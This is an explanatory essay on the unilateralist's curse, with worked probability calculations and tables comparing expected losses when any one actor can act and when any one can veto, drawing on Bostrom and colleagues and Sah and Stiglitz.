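# When One Optimist Can Act and When One Objector Can Block: Expected Harm under Each Rule

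## When the most optimistic or the most pessimistic judge decides for everyone

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people judge the same proposal, each with some error, and any one of them can settle the matter for everyone. If one approval is enough to go ahead, the most optimistic judge decides, and the group acts more often than it should. The group acts less often than it should when one refusal is enough to stop the proposal, because the most pessimistic judge then decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which opens with several invented cases. In one, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global temperature falls by almost a degree.

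The way the group combines its judgments makes it act too often, even if no member is greedy or foolish. A small numerical example shows how.

### Five towns and a lake

Suppose five towns share a lake, and any one of them could stock it with a new species of fish. The fish would spread through the lake, so it makes no difference which town releases them or whether more than one does. Counting both the better angling and the damage to the native fishery, the release would cause the towns a combined net loss of $1 million. A proposal's *true value*, V, is its net effect on the common good compared with doing nothing. Here, in millions of dollars, V = −1.

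No town knows V. Each has its own *estimate*, which equals V plus a random error. The table gives five made-up errors and the resulting estimates. The last column gives the estimates the same errors would produce if the fish were worth $1 million to the towns instead.

| Town | Error | Estimate if V = −1 | Estimate if V = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
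| C | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| E | −1.4 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The towns' errors cancel out, so their average estimate is exactly right, and four of the five correctly judge that the fish would do harm. Suppose each town is a *naive actor*, one that approves whenever its own estimate is above zero. Under the *one-can-act rule*, a proposal goes ahead if at least one actor chooses it, so Town A stocks the lake and the towns lose $1 million. Town A is *decisive*, meaning that its choice changes the outcome, given what the others do. It would still stock the lake if forty more towns correctly judged that the fish would do harm.

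Under the *one-can-block rule*, a proposal goes ahead only if every actor agrees, so each has a veto. This rule keeps the harmful fish out, since four towns veto it and one veto would be enough. The last column shows a case where the rule makes a mistake. The fish would now be worth having, the average estimate is again exactly right, and four towns are in favour, but Town E blocks the fish because its estimate is −0.4.

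The problem in both cases is selection. An error of +1.4 is no more likely than an error of −1.4, but only the first can affect the outcome under the one-can-act rule, and only the second under the one-can-block rule. More actors make this worse. If errors follow a bell curve, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above. The average of all the estimates, however, gets closer to V as the group grows. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 similarly shows that a majority of independent voters who are each right more often than not becomes more reliable as their number rises. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of this theorem. In their model, if V is one standard deviation of error below zero, four naive actors give about an even chance that at least one goes ahead.

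The lake shows what each rule does with one proposal. To judge a rule one also needs to know what sort of proposals come up, and four numbers describe that well enough for a calculation:

- the number of actors, N;
- the *noise*, σ, which is the standard deviation of an actor's error, or roughly the size of a typical miss (about 1 for the five towns);
- the *prior mean*, μ, which is the average true value of the proposals under consideration;
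- the *spread*, τ, which is the standard deviation of those true values.

The "prior" is what one could say about a proposal before anyone had looked into it. The *noise-to-signal ratio*, σ/τ, is the size of the actors' errors relative to the real differences between proposals. At a ratio of 0.1, the actors will usually agree on whether a proposal is good, so the choice of rule matters little. At a ratio of 1, half the variance in an actor's estimates is error, and the choice of rule matters a good deal.

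### What the model assumes

Bostrom and colleagues give all their actors the same goal. Each wants the initiative to go ahead if and only if it adds to the common good, and they disagree only about whether it does. The errors are symmetric around zero, so no actor leans toward yes or no. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the earlier working-paper version, explain in a note why the result is lopsided all the same. One mistaken actor is enough to bring about a harmful proposal, while the group misses a good one only if every actor errs on the side of caution. (Under the one-can-block rule the signs flip.)

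According to the same notes, a self-interested actor may also go ahead because its gain is other people's loss, or because it overrates the gain. An optimism bias can lead even a lone actor into harmful projects, without any selection of the most optimistic judge from a group. If a group shares a pessimism bias, the one-can-act rule might help by offsetting it, though the three researchers suspect that this is rare.

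The assumption that the errors are independent matters at least as much. If all five towns had hired the same consultant, they would all make the same error, and under either rule they would decide as a single judge would.

The same selection effect occurs in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an oil field's worth, for example, tends to win it and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Unlike bidders, who want a bargain for themselves, the actors in the unilateralist's curse want what is good for everyone.

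### Rabbits, Baldr and a treaty

The clearest historical case of the one-can-act rule in Bostrom and colleagues is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home".

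Geneticists have since confirmed that his choice set off the rabbit invasion of Australia. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared DNA from 187 rabbits, 62 of them from mainland Australia. They found that 57 of the 62 belonged to one closely related group spread over thousands of kilometres, and traced that group to the 24 animals that reached Melbourne for Austin on Christmas Day 1859. Rabbits now cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

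The genetics also complicates the example. Settlers had been importing rabbits since 1788, and for seventy years nearly all of these populations either died out or stayed where they were. Alves and colleagues attribute the different outcome of Austin's introduction to ancestry, since the earlier imports were mostly domestic animals and his were partly wild. The value of "introducing rabbits" therefore depended on who did it and with which rabbits, whereas in the model it is the same whoever acts. The harmlessness of the earlier rabbits makes Austin's optimism easier to understand. He also wanted rabbits to hunt on his own estate, so he was not making a disinterested judgment about the common good. The case does illustrate the rule well, because Austin needed nobody's agreement and nobody could reverse what he had done. Bostrom and colleagues note that irreversibility makes the curse worse,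 but that reversible mistakes do harm too, since people waste resources on undoing them or end up in a tug-of-war.

Their example of blocking comes from Norse myth. In *Gylfaginning*, Snorri Sturluson tells how Hel, who keeps the dead, agrees to give back the god Baldr if all things in the world weep for him, but will keep him "if any objects or refuses to weep". People, animals, stones, trees and metals all weep, but one giantess in a cave refuses, and Baldr stays with Hel. This is a one-can-block rule in which N is the number of things in the world. The example lacks shared goals, though. Sturluson adds that the giantess was presumably Loki in disguise, the god who had done most evil to the others. An enemy can use a veto as well as an honest pessimist can, but the curse concerns only the honest pessimist.

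Bostrom and colleagues also mention treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, works in nearly the same way, since it requires ratification by 44 named states. The treaty's own organisation, CTBTO, reported 178 ratifications in September 2025, with nine of the 44 still missing, in *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action for CTBT entry* (2025). A year later Tonga had raised the total to 179, but the same nine were missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification could not bring the treaty into force. No other single state's ratification could currently do so either, because even if China ratified, the other eight could still block the treaty.

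This case also departs from the model. The nine include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons and an obvious interest of their own in the question. Bostrom and colleagues say much the same of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Some vetoes presumably reflect national interest and others a different estimate of the common good, but the vetoing state will usually claim to be acting for the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

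Many decisions follow one rule at one stage and the other rule later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks how often it matters in practice. His example is a chemist whose computer screening turns up a promising malaria molecule along with a warning of side effects. The chemist should almost certainly pass it on, even though rival screeners might not, because drug development has many later stages designed to find side effects, where many people can stop the drug. Armstrong thinks the curse deserves most attention where no such safeguards exist, as with small chances of catastrophe, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives future artificial intelligence as an example of all three.

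### Three benchmarks for harm

Someone who calls a rule harmful may be comparing it with perfect knowledge, a single decider, or nobody acting. Whether the rule counts as harmful often depends on the comparison.

The *loss* from a rule is how far its result falls short of what a decider who knew V would have achieved. Every rule that relies on fallible judgment has some loss in the long run, so a loss alone is a weak reason to change the rule. Comparing the rule with one fallible decider isolates the effect of having several people who can each act or block. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this benchmark with a rule that lets the tallest person able to act decide for everyone. That person still makes mistakes, but height is unrelated to optimism, so the selection effect disappears. Comparing the rule with nobody acting shows whether there is *net harm*, an expected result worse than if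 the proposal had never been possible. That is the relevant comparison for someone wondering whether the option should exist.

The towns can illustrate this if they face several proposals and make the same five errors each time, which keeps the arithmetic short. One batch has three proposals, with true values of −1, +1 and +2. Another has four, with true values of −1, −1, −1 and +2. The totals are in millions of dollars, and "one town decides" is the average result of picking a town at random.

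| Who decides | Mixed batch (−1, +1, +2) | Mostly harmful batch (−1, −1, −1, +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows V | 3 | 2 |
| One town | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Any one can act | 2 | −1 |
| Any one can block | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed batch, both rules leave the towns $1 million worse off than perfect knowledge would and $0.6 million worse off than a single town deciding alone, but $2 million better off than if stocking the lake were impossible. In the mostly harmful batch, the one-can-act rule does net harm, while the one-can-block rule matches perfect knowledge and beats the single decider. The errors are the same in both batches and only the mix of true values differs, so the calculation needs μ and τ as well as σ and N.

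The distinction helps answer the best-known objection to the curse. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may count against their view, since much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought a leak would do no good. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue against them. But a good record for unilateral action shows only that it did better than nobody acting, as it does in the mixed batch. Another way of deciding might have kept most of the gains and avoided more of the failures.

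A stronger version of the objection, that deferring to the group would have made history go worse, needs a different reply. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may simply be easier to remember than failures, and that scholars in past ages were far too deferential to authority. Those scholars held back even from things they thought good, so they were not naive actors in the model's sense, and a rule that let any one of them act may have brought the amount of action closer to the right level. The 2013 version adds luck as a possible explanation. If the many unilateral steps in science and technology all depended on whether innovation in general would turn out well, they were something like one large gamble that happened to succeed. On that reading, the historical record is closer to a single observation than to thousands, and it is weak evidence about μ for a new class of proposals.

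## Working out the expected loss when any one actor can go ahead

The five errors in the towns example were made up. To find out how often towns in that position would release harmful fish, we have to let the errors vary. The usual assumption is that they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The rest of the calculation needs only N, σ, μ and τ, and can be done in a spreadsheet.

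### The chance that someone acts

With one town, a true value V of −1 and noise of 1 (both in millions of dollars), the town approves if V plus its error is above zero, so its error has to exceed +1. We can find the chance of this using Φ (capital phi), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. (In most spreadsheets the function is NORM.S.DIST.) Since Φ(1) = 0.841, the error stays below +1 with probability 0.841, and the town wrongly approves with probability 0.159.

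For any other noise level σ, one actor declines with probability Φ(−V/σ) and approves with probability 1 − Φ(−V/σ). *The Efficiency of Mediocrity* (Kretschmer and Jaspersen, 2020) uses the same calculation to model how organisations screen projects, except that its evaluator approves only if the estimate clears a hurdle R. A naive actor is an evaluator with R = 0.

Nobody acts only if every actor declines. If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, so all five towns decline with probability 0.841⁵ = 0.42. In the other 58% of cases at least one town stocks the lake. In general:

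Chance of action = 1 − Φ(−V/σ)^N

Bostrom and colleagues give this formula for any distribution of errors, with F in place of Φ. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, had already reached the same expression from the economics of organisations. In their "polyarchy", a project passes from unit to unit until one accepts it or all have rejected it. If each unit accepts with probability p, the organisation accepts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The formula therefore does not require the actors to decide at the same time. The towns could consider the proposal years apart, and the fifth could still accept it after four had rejected it.

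The table gives the chance that at least one naive actor goes ahead when V is one standard deviation of error below zero.

| Number of actors | Chance of action at V = −σ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 3 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that this chance passes 50% "for just four agents". It is just under 50% with four agents and passes 50% with five, but this doesn't affect their argument. The last row fits their example of twenty nations that can each cool the planet. If the harm from cooling equalled one standard deviation of the nations' errors in estimating it, some nation would almost certainly go ahead. Even at two standard deviations, the chance would be 37%.

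In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance of a mistaken action rises towards 1 as N grows. If each actor independently declines with some probability below 1, the chance that all N decline is that probability raised to the power N, which shrinks towards zero. The exception is a proposal so bad that no actor could make a large enough mistake to go ahead with it. This requires an upper limit on the size of errors, so it can't happen if errors follow a bell curve, which has no such limit.

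### The loss at each true value

On a harmful proposal, the group's expected loss is the size of the harm times the chance of action. For a good proposal the loss is V times the chance that everyone declines. With σ = 1 this gives:

| True value V | Chance that one of five acts | Expected loss, any of five can act | Expected loss, one decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| −2 | 11% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
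| −1 | 58% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 84% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| −0.1 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| +0.5 | 99.7% | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| +1 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.16 |

The single decider's expected loss is the same for a good proposal as for an equally harmful one. The five actors lose almost nothing on good proposals but more than the single decider on harmful ones.

The five actors' expected loss is largest when the proposal is moderately bad, with a true value V of about −0.98. When V is closer to zero, at least one actor nearly always goes ahead by mistake, but this does little harm. When V is far below zero, going ahead would do much more harm, but an actor would have to make an enormous error to think a proposal with V = −3 was good, and errors that large are rare among five actors.

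As the number of actors grows, the worst case moves further down.

| Number of actors | True value with the largest expected loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 (and +0.75) | 0.17 |
| 5 | −0.98 | 0.58 |
| 20 | −1.39 | 1.14 |
| 100 | −1.96 | 1.80 |

Extra actors add little when somebody would probably have acted anyway. At V = −0.5, five actors go ahead 84% of the time, so another 95 can raise the chance by at most 16 points. At V = −2, the same 95 raise the chance from 11% to 90%, and the expected loss from 0.22 to 1.80. A large group of naive actors is therefore dangerous mainly because it carries out seriously bad proposals that a small group would usually leave alone.

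Both tables work for other levels of noise if one reads true values and losses in units of σ. If the towns' errors were typically $3 million, a fish that cost them $3 million would have the 58% chance in the table, and the expected loss would be 0.58 × $3 million, or about $1.7 million.

The row for −3 depends more than the others on the bell curve's thin tails. If the errors instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, with the same standard deviation of 1, the loss at V = −1 would fall from 0.58 to 0.48, while the loss at V = −3 would rise from 0.02 to 0.11. People who are usually close but occasionally very wrong do less damage with mildly bad proposals and more with terrible ones. The small losses the formula gives for rare and very harmful actions are therefore suspect.

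### Averaging over the proposals that come up

To judge the rule itself rather than its effect on one proposal, we weight each true value by how common it is. We assume that true values follow a normal distribution with μ = 0 and τ = 1, so half the proposals are good, and we keep σ = 1.

A spreadsheet can do the calculation by listing true values from −4 to +4 in steps of 0.5, multiplying each by its chance of action and by the height of the bell curve at that point, adding up the products, and multiplying the sum by the step size. For five naive actors under the one-can-act rule, the result is 0.211 per proposal.

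When σ = τ and μ = 0, a shortcut also makes it easier to see where the number comes from. No one goes ahead only if all five errors are smaller than −V. Like the errors, −V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so −V and the five errors are six draws from the same curve. The chance that −V is the largest of the six is one in six, and when it is, it averages 1.267, the expected maximum of six such draws. The group therefore avoids an average harm of 1.267 in one case out of six, which adds 0.211 to the expected value. Always going ahead would yield μ, which is zero, so the rule's expected value is 0.211.

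For N actors, the same reasoning gives the expected maximum of N + 1 draws, divided by N + 1. Auction theory uses these maxima to correct bids for the winner's curse, and the textbook section *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* has a table of them by number of bidders. The shortcut also gives the share of proposals that go ahead, N/(N + 1). Five naive actors carry out 83% of proposals, although only half are worth carrying out.

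Other ways of using the same judgments do better:

| Who decides (μ = 0, τ = σ = 1) | Expected value per proposal |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows V | 0.399 |
| Five actors who average their estimates | 0.364 |
| Majority vote of five | 0.352 |
| Any two of five can act together | 0.318 |
| One decider | 0.282 |
| Any one of five can act | 0.211 |

If the units are millions of dollars, the towns earn $211,000 per proposal under the one-can-act rule, $282,000 if one town decides, and $364,000 if they average their estimates and act when the average is above zero. Averaging is the best the five can do with their own information, and Bostrom and colleagues use it as their model of fully shared information. Every row with five actors uses the same five estimates, so the $153,000 gap between averaging and the one-can-act rule comes entirely from how the group combines them.

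For a single judge, or a group that acts on its average, a formula replaces the spreadsheet. Let s be the noise in the estimate behind the decision. Estimates are then normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²), and their positive part averages 0.399 times that. Because each estimate includes error, the true value averages only τ²/(τ² + s²) of the estimate. Multiplying the two gives 0.399 × τ²/√(τ² + s²). A single judge has s = 1, which gives 0.282. Averaging five independent estimates divides the noise by √5, so s = 0.447 and the result is 0.364.

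Much of the damage seems to come from a single optimist. In the row for two actors, requiring one other actor to agree raises the expected value from 0.211 to 0.318, which recovers well over half of what the group loses compared with perfect knowledge. A third signature, which makes a majority, adds only 0.034. This agrees with a result of Sah and Stiglitz for projects that are either good or bad. Majority rule is the best threshold for a committee if a project picked at random is worth zero on average and people are as likely to reject a good one as to accept a bad one.

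With one decider, the expected loss relative to perfect knowledge is 0.117, half from approving bad proposals and half from missing good ones. With five actors, the loss is 0.188. Missed good proposals account for 0.0005 of that, and harmful proposals that somebody carried out account for the rest.

When μ = 0, adding a second actor leaves the expected value at 0.282. The second actor changes the outcome only when the first declines and the second approves, and that split is as likely for a proposal worth +v as for one worth −v, so the extra proposals are worth zero on average. A third actor matters only if the first two decline, which is more likely when the proposal is bad. From the third actor on, the expected value falls steadily, to 0.257 with three actors, 0.144 with ten, 0.090 with twenty and 0.025 with a hundred.

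The figures here assume naive actors, who take their estimates at face value. The single analyst in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) does the same, ranking several options by their estimates and picking the top one. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, fairly criticizes informal discussions for often leaving out how irrational the actors in the central result are. Actors who allowed for their position by demanding a higher estimate before acting would lose less.

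### How much the noise matters

These averages are for a noise-to-signal ratio of 1. With μ = 0 and τ = 1, someone who knew V would get 0.399 on average. The alternatives compare as follows.

| Noise-to-signal ratio | Five average their estimates | One decider | Any one of five can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.326 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.093 |

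At a ratio of 0.5, the one-can-act rule still captures 82% of what perfect knowledge would, so the towns might reasonably decide that a better procedure is not worth the meetings it would require. At a ratio of 2, the rule captures only 23%, while averaging the same five poor estimates would capture 75%.

When errors are large, the highest of five estimates is above zero for nearly any proposal, so almost everything goes ahead under the one-can-act rule and the actors' information hardly affects the result. If the estimates are pure noise, each actor approves half the time, and at least one of the five approves, on average, 31 of every 32 proposals. Noise makes averaging worse too, but averaging still cancels part of the error.

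Better judgment and a better rule are therefore partial substitutes. Halving the noise ratio from 2 to 1 raises what five actors get under the one-can-act rule from 0.093 to 0.211, but they would get more by averaging their estimates with the ratio still at 2. When the actors can talk to one another, averaging is presumably also easier than halving everyone's errors.

### When the option does net harm

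So far the one-can-act rule has done better on average than letting nobody act, even with a hundred actors. This follows from setting μ = 0, which makes a proposal worth +v as likely as one worth −v. The chance that somebody acts rises with a proposal's true value, so the expected gain from the +v proposals exceeds the expected loss from the −v proposals. This holds for any number of actors and any amount of noise.

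A more general version splits the expected value into two parts:

Expected value = μ × (share of proposals that go ahead) + screening gain

The screening gain is the covariance between a proposal's true value and its chance of going ahead. It cannot be negative as long as better proposals are at least as likely to go ahead as worse ones. So if the average true value, μ, is zero or higher, the one-can-act rule does no net harm, whether or not the true values follow a bell curve. The towns' two batches are consistent with this, since the mixed one averaged +0.67 and the mostly harmful one −0.25.

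A negative μ is necessary for net harm but not sufficient, because the screening gain can outweigh it. The next table again has τ = σ = 1.

| Prior mean μ | Someone who knows V | One decider | Any one of five can act | Share that goes ahead with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.282 | 0.211 | 83% |
| −0.5 | 0.198 | 0.084 | −0.065 | 71% |
| −1 | 0.083 | −0.020 | −0.220 | 55% |

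At μ = −0.5, the first part of the formula for five actors is −0.5 × 0.707, or −0.354, and the screening gain is 0.289, so the total is −0.065. A single decider has a slightly smaller screening gain, 0.265, but approves only 36% of proposals, so its total is +0.084. The five actors do worse because they carry out about twice as many proposals from a pool in which the average proposal does harm, not because they are worse at telling good proposals from bad.

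In the top row, by contrast, the average proposal is good by half a standard deviation, and five actors who can each go ahead do marginally better than one decider because the extra good proposals they accept outweigh the extra bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz find the same pattern in their model, where a better portfolio of projects justifies having more units that can each accept a project, and improves a polyarchy's performance relative to a committee's. An advocate of unilateral action who believes that most new ideas in some field are good can therefore accept every step of the calculation and disagree only about the value of μ.

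The break-even point is the value of μ at which the expected value of having the option is exactly zero. For one naive decider with σ = τ it is about −0.87, and for five under the one-can-act rule about −0.36. In terms of the proposals themselves, one decider does net harm only if fewer than about 19% of them are good. For five actors who can each go ahead, the line is at about 36%. It also depends on the noise:

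| Noise-to-signal ratio | Break-even μ, one decider | Break-even μ, any one of five can act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.86 | −1.03 |
| 1 | −0.87 | −0.36 |
| 2 | −0.41 | −0.11 |

These figures are in units of τ. If the true values of the towns' proposals and the errors both had a spread of $2 million, five towns would start to do net harm when the average proposal cost them about $720,000.

More actors push the break-even point towards zero. At a ratio of 1 it is about −0.11 with twenty actors and −0.03 with a hundred. This follows from the two-part formula. If the actors are naive and their errors are unbounded, the share of proposals that go ahead approaches 100% as N grows, so almost nothing is screened out and the expected value tends to μ. Whether a very large group is better off with the option then depends only on whether the average proposal is good or bad.

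## Working out the expected loss when any one actor can block

Suppose the five towns agree that nobody stocks the lake unless all five sign. A naive town signs with probability 1 − Φ(−V/σ), which equals Φ(V/σ) because the bell curve is symmetric. If the errors are independent, the N probabilities multiply as before:

Chance of approval = Φ(V/σ)^N

If the fish are worth $1 million and the noise has a standard deviation of $1 million, each town signs with probability 0.841, and all five sign with probability 0.841⁵ = 0.42. In the other 58% of cases, at least one town blocks a release that would have been good for everyone. This equals the chance, under the one-can-act rule, that some town releases fish that cost the towns $1 million. The next table, with σ = 1, shows the same symmetry in every row.

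| True value V | Chance that all five approve | Expected loss, any of five can block | Expected loss, any of five can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | under 0.01% | under 0.0001 | 0.22 |
| −1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.58 |
| −0.5 | 0.3% | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| +0.5 | 16% | 0.42 | 0.001 |
| +1 | 42% | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| +2 | 89% | 0.22 | under 0.0001 |

Five actors with vetoes block nearly all harmful proposals, but also many that aren't harmful. To have an even chance of approval, a proposal must be worth 1.13σ when five actors hold a veto, 1.82σ when twenty do, and 2.46σ when a hundred do. With a single decider, any proposal worth more than zero has a better than even chance.

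### Why the losses mirror each other

Let v be positive. When any one actor can block, the group loses v if anyone blocks a proposal worth +v. All N approve it with probability Φ(v/σ)^N, so the expected loss is v × (1 − Φ(v/σ)^N). The expected loss is the same for a proposal worth −v under the one-can-act rule, because the group loses v if anyone carries it out and all N decline it with the same probability, Φ(v/σ)^N.

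The rarer mistakes match too. A proposal worth −v gets past every veto with probability Φ(−v/σ)^N, and under the one-can-act rule everybody passes up a proposal worth +v with the same probability. So for every true value:

Loss at V when any one can block = loss at −V when any one can act

We can also see this with less algebra if we treat leaving the lake alone as a proposal. Its value relative to stocking the lake is −V, and any one town can bring it about by refusing to sign, so a veto is a unilateral act in favour of the status quo.

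Bostrom and colleagues call blocking "formally equivalent" to the original problem with the sign reversed, but they don't work out the equivalence. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, likewise describes unanimity as the same problem in reverse, with the most pessimistic agent deciding the outcome. The essay *EA and the current funding situation*, about the effective altruism movement's finances, calls the blocking version the "bureaucrat's curse".

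The proof relies on symmetric errors. If most actors were slightly too optimistic and a few were far too pessimistic, one would have to flip the errors along with V, and the two rules would no longer have equal expected losses on proposals of opposite value. With symmetric errors, the results on the size of the loss carry over from the one-can-act rule. With five actors who can each veto, the expected loss is largest when a proposal is worth +0.98σ. With twenty, it is largest at +1.39σ, where it reaches 1.14σ. So a large group of naive vetoers does harm mainly by turning down proposals that are clearly worth having.

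### Which rule loses more over many proposals

If true values are symmetric around zero (μ = 0), a proposal worth +v is as common as one worth −v, and the two rules lose the same amount on average. With τ = σ = 1 and five actors, the one-can-block rule also loses 0.188 per proposal and has an expected value of 0.211. But it lets through only one proposal in six, compared with five in six under the one-can-act rule.

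When μ is not zero, its sign determines which rule is worse, provided the true values have a single peak at μ and are symmetric around it. The proof uses the fact that the rules differ only when the group is split, since a proposal goes ahead under both rules if everyone approves and fails under both if everyone declines. When the group is split, the one-can-act rule yields V and the one-can-block rule yields zero, so the gap between them is the total value of the proposals that split the group.

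If each actor approves with probability p = Φ(V/σ), the group splits with probability 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. Changing the sign of V swaps p and 1 − p, so a proposal worth +v splits the group as often as one worth −v. If μ is positive, +v is more common than −v because it lies nearer to the peak of the distribution of V. Split proposals then have positive value on average, and the one-can-block rule has the larger expected loss because it rejects them all. If μ is negative, split proposals do harm on average, so the one-can-act rule, which carries them all out, has the larger expected loss.

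The following table has five actors, with τ = σ = 1.

| Prior mean μ | Someone who knows V | One decider | Any one of five can act | Any one of five can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.083 | 0.980 | 1.031 | 0.780 |
| +0.5 | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.435 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.282 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| −0.5 | 0.198 | 0.084 | −0.065 | 0.088 |
| −1 | 0.083 | −0.020 | −0.220 | 0.031 |

At μ = +0.5, about 63% of proposals split the five actors, and the average split proposal is worth about 0.24. This accounts for the 0.153 gap between the one-can-act rule (0.588) and the veto rule (0.435). At μ = −0.5 the order reverses. The veto rule has an expected value of 0.088, slightly more than the single decider's 0.084, while the one-can-act rule does net harm.

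The last column takes no new spreadsheet. Under the one-can-act rule, the group earns what it would get from carrying out everything, which is μ, plus the harm it avoids when all five decline. By the mirror, that avoided harm is what five vetoers would earn in a pool with mean −μ. Hence:

Value if any one can act, at μ = μ + value if any one can block, at −μ

At μ = +0.5 this gives 0.588 = 0.5 + 0.088.

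By the same identity, the veto rule's counterpart to net harm is that the group would do better by approving every proposal unexamined. For five vetoers with σ = τ, this happens once μ rises above about +0.36, when fewer than roughly 36% of proposals are harmful. At μ = +0.5, the group earns 0.435 under the veto rule but would earn 0.5 by approving everything.

The one-can-block rule can cause net harm in the ordinary sense, but only when nearly all proposals are bad. For five actors with σ = τ, the break-even μ is about −4.1, at which only about one proposal in 50,000 is good. Under the one-can-act rule, it was −0.36. Someone who cares only about avoiding net harm will therefore nearly always prefer vetoes, but anyone who counts missed benefits equally has to know whether μ is above or below zero to choose between the rules.

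### Firms, bureaus and split decisions

Economists worked out much of this before the curse was named. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a draft of an article published the following year, compare two ways of screening projects. In a polyarchy of two firms, either firm can accept a project. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher bureau, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. If each screener accepts a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². Sah and Stiglitz were modelling market and bureaucratic economies, though they say the model also applies within a large firm.

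A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so neither form is better everywhere. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a shorter paper, give the condition for choosing between them. Suppose a fraction a of projects are good and earn x₁ each, while the rest are bad and lose x₂ each. A screener approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. The polyarchy is better if

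a × x₁ × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) × x₂ × p₂(1 − p₂)

and the hierarchy is better if the inequality runs the other way. Each side is half the expected gain or loss from projects on which the two screeners disagree. If a project with one vote for and one against is worth taking, a single yes should suffice, and there was no point in a second review. If it isn't, both should have to agree.

Suppose two lenient reviewers each approve 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, half the projects are good, and the stakes are equal. Then p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.09 and p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.21, so requiring both approvals is better. Per project, in units of the stake, the hierarchy earns 0.36, a single reviewer 0.30 and the polyarchy 0.24. The polyarchy would do better than the hierarchy only if more than 70% of the projects were good. The example also qualifies the rule about the sign of μ, which assumed actors equally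 likely to err in either direction. Here the average project is worth zero, but vetoes are still better because the reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one.

Sah and Stiglitz held each screener's accuracy fixed in this comparison. In one of their examples, the ranking reversed when screeners could choose their cut-offs to take account of the other screeners. This is a reason not to apply the condition to people who already correct for their position.

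The shape of the payoff distribution also matters. Kretschmer and Jaspersen contrast venture capital, where most projects lose a little and a few earn a great deal, with the opposite case of rare but large losses. They argue that the two call for different organisations even if the average payoff is the same, and use this to explain why the US Food and Drug Administration puts drugs through several stages. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, however, a longer tail of losses makes the polyarchy look better, provided the chance of acceptance rises linearly with a project's value.

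The disagreement depends on how easy the rare disasters are to recognise. Suppose nine proposals in ten are worth +1 and the tenth is worth −9, so that the average is zero, and five actors judge them with errors of standard deviation σ = 1. Almost nobody would mistake a −9 for a good proposal. The one-can-act rule yields an average of 0.90 per proposal and the one-can-block rule only 0.38, because its vetoes stop many good proposals. Now suppose each actor approves a disaster half the time because it is well hidden. The one-can-act rule lets nearly all the disasters through and yields 0.03, while the one-can-block rule still yields 0.35. Vetoes add very little protection when the dangerous proposals are obvious, but a drug with a rare fatal side effect is closer to the second case, so several stages of approval make sense for it.

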